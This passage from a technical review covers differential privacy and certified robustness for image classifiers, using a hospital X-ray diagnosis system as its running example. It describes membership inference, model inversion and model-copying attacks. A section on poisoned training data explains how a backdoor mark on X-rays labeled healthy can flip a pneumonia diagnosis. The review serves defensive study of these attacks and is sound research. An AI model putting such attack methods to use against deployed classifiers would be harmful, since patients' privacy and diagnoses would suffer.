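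The study measured the membership advantage, which is twice the amount by which an attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. The advantage against robust models was up to 4.5 times as large as against ordinary models on a set of face photographs, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For example, if an attack is right 55% of the time against an ordinary model, its advantage is 10%, and an attack with 4.5 times that advantage is right 72.5% of the time.

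This is probably because adversarial training makes predictions stable around the training images, and this stability only partly carries over to new images. The robust CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues was right on 99% of its training images and 87% of test images. An ordinary model had a much smaller gap, with 100% and 95%. Each training image also has more influence on a robust model, because it determines the prediction for the region around it.

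Song and colleagues designed two attacks to exploit this. In the first, the attacker alters the record as in an adversarial attack and checks how confident the model remains. In the second, which works against verifiable defences, the attacker uses the proven worst-case prediction. Both attacks were more accurate than the usual one, which uses the model's confidence on the unaltered record. But the new attacks only partly explain the higher risk. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) notes that robust models were more exposed whether the attacker used the loss on the original record or on the altered one.

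These figures are averages over all records, and the study predates LiRA. *DeMem* (2024) proposes a form of robust training that memorizes less. It uses LiRA and measures the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. That is a better measure, but Jebreel and Sánchez showed that it can also mislead if the tested models are overconfident on their training records.

Part of the extra leakage in 2019 may therefore have come from overfitting rather than robustness. The best recent robust models, trained with huge numbers of generated images, are about as accurate on new CIFAR-10 images as ordinary models, and they may leak less. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays is closer to the 2019 situation, so adversarial training will probably increase its risk of leakage unless it also trains privately. The privacy bound holds for any loss function, including an adversarial one.

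### The dispute over private training and robustness

Researchers disagree about whether private training makes a model easier to fool. Wu and colleagues review three studies of the question. Tursynbek and colleagues found that models trained with DP-SGD were sometimes more vulnerable to small input changes than ordinary models. Boenisch and colleagues found the same in further experiments, and showed that badly chosen training settings can cause gradient masking. Zhang and Bu found that combining DP-SGD with adversarial training could produce robust models, but only when the clipping limit and learning rate were smaller than the values that gave the highest accuracy.

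These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a developer tunes a private model only for accuracy, its weakness against adversarial examples doesn't show what DP-SGD could achieve with other settings. Gradient masking also makes the findings harder to compare, because a private model can seem robust to one attack and fail against another.

Clipping can also make some images safer and others more vulnerable. In ordinary training, an X-ray of a rare disease can change the model's weights much more than an X-ray of a common disease. Clipping prevents this, so the model may never learn the rare case properly.

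Wu and colleagues found signs of this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each test image, they measured how steeply the loss rises when the pixels change slightly. For a typical image, the loss was much less steep after DP-SGD than after ordinary training. But another group of images had very steep losses after DP-SGD, probably because the model had not learned the rarer examples. An average over all images can therefore favour either kind of training, depending on the dataset and the size of that group.

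Unfinished training is another possible cause. The noise slows learning, and a developer may have to stop early to stay within the chosen ε. An unfinished model's loss tends to be steeper around new images, which makes adversarial examples easier to find.

Wu and colleagues trained their private models with settings known to work well, then smoothed both private and ordinary models. With σ = 0.5, they certified 50.0% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.25 after private training, compared with 31.8% after ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, private training did worse, at 29.8% compared with 34.9%. A different clipping rule raised the private models' result to 55.9% on MNIST but lowered it to 27.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Private training can therefore raise or lower robustness, and a result from one dataset or choice of settings may not hold for another.

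### Private training on noisy copies

To get useful radii from smoothing, the hospital has to train its classifier on noisy images. This affects privacy because each noisy copy still contains information about the patient's X-ray. Suppose the program treats an X-ray and two noisy copies as three separate examples and clips each gradient to length C. One patient can then change the sum of the gradients by up to 3C, so the program has to add three times as much noise to the sum for the same privacy guarantee.

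Wu and colleagues avoid this in their method, DP-CERT, by averaging the gradients before clipping them. De and colleagues had introduced this technique in 2022 to make private models more accurate. For the hospital, DP-CERT would work as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of X-rays, as in ordinary DP-SGD.
2. For each X-ray in the batch, it makes K noisy copies and keeps the original as well. The noise has the same σ as the smoothing at inference.
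3. It computes a gradient for the original and for each copy, using the correct label for all of them.
4. It averages these K + 1 gradients and clips the average to length C.
5. It adds up the clipped averages of all the X-rays in the batch, adds the usual privacy noise and updates the weights.
6. After training, it smooths the finished classifier and computes a certified radius for each uploaded image.

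The contribution of one X-ray to a training step is

clip( (∇L(x₀) + ∇L(x₁) + … + ∇L(x_K)) / (K + 1) ),

where x₀ is the original and the others are its noisy copies. Everything that the step learns from this patient's X-ray passes through this one average. Its length is at most C however many copies the program makes, so the copies don't increase ε. The argument also holds if the copies are adversarial examples instead of random ones.

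Smoothing a private model as the last step does not weaken its privacy guarantee, because smoothing is post-processing. The smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier, including one trained with DP-SGD, so both proofs apply unchanged to the same model.

The random noise in the copies might hide some information about the X-ray, but Wu and colleagues don't count this towards the guarantee. Counting it would require a limit on the size of the inputs, and the program also trains on the original X-ray without noise.

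The main drawback is extra computation, since each copy needs its own gradient. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, using more copies hardly changed the certified accuracy, so they used only one copy per image on CIFAR-10 and two on the other datasets.

### What the combination achieved

All the private models in the study had ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which limits any membership attack to a true positive rate of about 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows results for σ = 0.25, with certified accuracy measured at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25.

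| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, certified accuracy | MNIST, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% | 55.5% | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% | 53.2% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 87.6% | 41.8% | 75.8% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only about two percentage points. Clean accuracy was measured without smoothing, so it overstates how often the smoothed system would be right.

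In the first two CIFAR-10 rows, certified accuracy falls from 9.5% to 3.3% with private training, but this difference says little about whether private training damages robustness. Both models are useless for smoothing, since a classifier that gave every image the same class would reach 10% at any radius. On MNIST, where both models work reasonably well, the private model has the higher certified accuracy.

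Wu and colleagues also tested more elaborate forms of training. Using adversarial copies instead of randomly noised ones raised the CIFAR-10 result from 41.8% to 44.3% at σ = 0.25, but lowered it from 35.5% to 31.9% at σ = 0.5. Two methods that add an extra term to the loss did only about as well as plain noise, even though such methods had clearly helped in non-private training. Wu and colleagues recommend plain noisy copies for training from scratch. For fine-tuning a pretrained model, they recommend also training it to give similar probabilities to an image and its noisy copies, which gave higher clean accuracy.

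The study doesn't include a non-private model trained on noisy images, so it can't show how much the privacy guarantee lowered certified accuracy. For a rough comparison, Lin and colleagues' non-private network, trained on noisy images, certified 41.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.5. With the same σ, the private model certified only 35.5% at the smaller radius of 0.25. The networks and the number of noisy copies differed, but the gap suggests that privacy still lowered certified accuracy considerably.

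For CIFAR-10, the guarantee of ε = 3 protects only the CIFAR-10 images, because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer that had been pretrained on ImageNet without differential privacy. The usual objection to private fine-tuning on top of public pretraining therefore applies. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models started from random weights, so their guarantee covers all their training images.

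### Earlier attempts to combine the guarantees

DP-CERT had three main predecessors, all of which changed DP-SGD more heavily:

- **SecureSGD**, by Phan and colleagues in 2019, used PixelDP for robustness and added different amounts of noise to different parts of the gradient.
- **StoBatch**, by Phan and colleagues in 2020, trained an additional network to reconstruct the images privately, then trained the classifier on the reconstructions with adversarial training.
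- **TransDenoiser**, by Tang and colleagues in 2022, combined a pretrained classifier with a denoiser and perturbed gradients with respect to the input during training.

Wu and colleagues report that DP-CERT beat all three on CIFAR-10. They copied the older methods' results from Tang and colleagues' paper and tried to reproduce its experimental setting, rather than run the methods themselves, because these were complex and had no open-source versions in the software they used. Their classifier was smaller than TransDenoiser's but had a newer design, so part of DP-CERT's advantage may come from the network.

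The size of the advantage is also unclear. The abstract reports an increase of up to 2.5 times over the best earlier method, but the discussion reports an improvement of more than 250% at a radius of 0.7, which would be more than 3.5 times. DP-CERT's simpler training procedure is an advantage either way, since the method needs no denoiser at inference and works with standard software for private training.

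### Certificates against poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some training X-rays and makes sure they are labeled "healthy". The classifier learns to associate the mark with that label. Later, the attacker adds the mark to an X-ray with pneumonia to change the diagnosis. A smoothing certificate for the finished classifier doesn't cover this attack, because the attacker has already influenced the weights.

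Differential privacy helps because it limits the effect of each training record. If a few records can only slightly change the probability that a newly trained model answers "pneumonia", they can't overturn a large majority among many such models. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this limit with noise on the input:

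1. The program trains many models with DP-SGD on the same data, with new random batches and noise each time.
2. The models vote on noisy copies of the test image.
3. For a given number of changed records and a given size of input change, the program combines the effects of the training noise and the input noise. The result is a function δ(ε), the smallest valid δ for each ε.
4. After the attack, the leading class keeps at least e^(−ε) · (pA − δ(ε)) of the votes, for every ε. The program uses the ε that gives the highest value.
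5. It finds a similar upper limit for every other class, and issues a certificate if the leading class stays ahead.

PixelDP also uses the inequality in step 4, but the new method chooses the best ε for each class, so its guarantee is as strong as one from a full trade-off curve. It can also combine types of noise for which no simple formula exists.

A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of noise work together. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of about 128 from 50,000 images. Over eight passes through the data, the approximation μ ≈ q√T/σ gives 0.048 for one added or removed image, and about 0.48 for ten. Suppose the attacker can also change the test image by 0.25 in the ℓ2 norm, and the input noise has σ = 0.5. This change has μ = 0.5, so the total is √(0.48² + 0.5²), or about 0.69. If the leading class has 90% of the votes, it keeps at least

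Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.69) ≈ 72%.

By the same approximation, the prediction is safe against up to 24 added or removed training images, about 0.05% of the dataset.

The certificate applies to the vote of many models, not to any one of them, because a single private model may be one of the few that give the wrong answer. Training many models can also weaken privacy, because an attacker who sees all of the hospital's models can combine what they reveal about a patient. With 1,000 models, the μ for one record in the CIFAR-10 example rises from 0.048 to about 1.5. This raises the highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% from about 0.12% to nearly 6%.

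According to the same paper, a 2023 certificate by Liu and colleagues did not account for the larger change in the gradient sum when an attacker alters several records. The paper corrects this and gets a tighter bound by treating each combination of added and removed records separately.

The method also works without DP-SGD. For example, the program can divide the training data into 100 parts and train one model on each. Adding or removing one record then affects at most one of these models, which corresponds to ε = 0 and δ = 1%. That δ would be far too large to protect patients' privacy, but against poisoning it means the leading class loses at most one percentage point of the votes.

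Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also certify without private training. Their program trains each model on a small random sample of the data, adding noise to the images and optionally to the labels. It also adds noise to the test image at inference. The attacker has separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the size of the change to each, the changes to labels and the change to the test image.

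Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of the hospital's 10,000 X-rays, and each model trains on 100 random draws from them. On average, a model sees only one altered X-ray, and about 37% of the models see none. If a model's sample contains s altered X-rays, each changed by at most a, and the attacker changes the test image by at most b, then the noise with standard deviation σ has to hide a difference of

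μ = √(s · a² + b²) / σ.

The program averages the resulting bounds over the possible values of s. An earlier method, RAB, adds noise to the images but trains every model on the whole dataset, including all the altered images. On a test with only the digits 1 and 7, RAB's certified accuracy fell to a trivial level once more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method still certified over 45% of the images when 2% was poisoned.

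Noise on the images helped only against small changes. On the full MNIST dataset, when the attacker could change each poisoned image by 2 in the ℓ2 norm, the certificate was hardly better than one that allowed unlimited changes. Noise on the labels improved on plain subsampling only in tasks with two classes. The method also requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Protecting the uploaded image

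Differential privacy protects the X-rays in the training data, but not the one a patient uploads for diagnosis. Someone who sees the diagnosis may be able to infer something about that X-ray. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robustness certificate limits such inferences.

They define an input as (R, α)-robustly private if, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the classifier gives the same class to every input within a distance of R. With smoothing, R is the certified radius and α is the sampling error. Suppose an attacker knows that a patient uploaded one of two X-rays within this distance of each other, and considers both equally likely. If the classifier gives both the same class, the attacker can only guess and is right half the time. If it doesn't, the attacker may always be right. The attacker's total chance of success is therefore at most

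(1 − α) · 1/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2.

With α = 1%, this is 50.5%. Any smoothed classifier has this property, including one trained with DP-CERT, so the hospital can have one guarantee for its training records and another for uploaded images. The guarantee for images covers only the predicted class. If the hospital also publishes the certified radius, an observer may learn more.

This protection is narrow for images. X-rays of two different patients usually differ by much more than a certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't hide who uploaded the image. It can hide a small detail, such as the faint lung nodule in the earlier example, but only because the classifier ignores it, and ignoring a nodule is a serious fault in a diagnostic tool.

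The idea suits tables of personal data better, because a distance can correspond to a range of ages or weights. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on insurance records to identify high-risk patients. Their attacker knew everything about a patient except age, saw that the classifier had labelled the patient high-risk, and searched for the youngest age that would give the same label. Smoothing made the attacker's estimate somewhat less precise, but it considerably reduced the classifier's accuracy. Without smoothing, the median range of possible ages, counted up to 60, was 23.5 years, and accuracy was 100%. Moderate smoothing gave a range of 27.7 years and an accuracy of 92.9%, and the strongest smoothing gave about 30 years and 84.2%.

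Jin and colleagues also tested smoothing against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a typical image of a class, such as one person's face. The attacker starts with an artificial image, makes small changes and follows those that alter the predicted class in the desired direction. Smoothing hides the effect of many of these changes. On a face classifier, it reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 21% while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. With more noise, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time.

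These results are weaker evidence than the theorem. The classifier in this test always returned a class without checking whether it could certify a radius, so smoothing served as an empirical defence. An attacker might do better with larger changes that the noise doesn't hide.

Jin and colleagues also claim a better balance between privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD, which reduced the attack's success to 17% but lowered accuracy to 61.7%. But their DP-SGD models used ε values between 3.25 million and 115 million. They acknowledge that such values give no meaningful privacy guarantee, and argue that a smaller ε would have made the classifier too inaccurate to use. Their test therefore compares smoothing with slightly noisy training, not with useful differential privacy. DP-SGD also has a different purpose. It limits what the model reveals about individual training records, but a typical image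 of a class may depend on many of them.

In another test, smoothing did not reliably prevent an attacker from copying a classifier. The attacker sent many images to a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a new model on its answers. More noise made both the copy and the original less accurate. Even if each answer hides small differences between inputs, an attacker can learn from many answers how the classifier divides images into classes.
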